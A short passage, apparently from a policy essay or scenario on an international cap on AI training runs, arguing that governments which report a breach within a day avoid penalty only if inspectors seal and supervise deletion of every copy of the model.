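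Governments should also benefit from reporting breaches themselves, as Russia did when it admitted its problem and received help. If a government reports within a day that one of its companies has broken the cap, it should face no penalty. But it could abuse this rule by secretly ordering a run, waiting for the result and then blaming the company. To avoid the penalty, the government should therefore have to let inspectors seal every known copy of the model and supervise the deletion of those copies.
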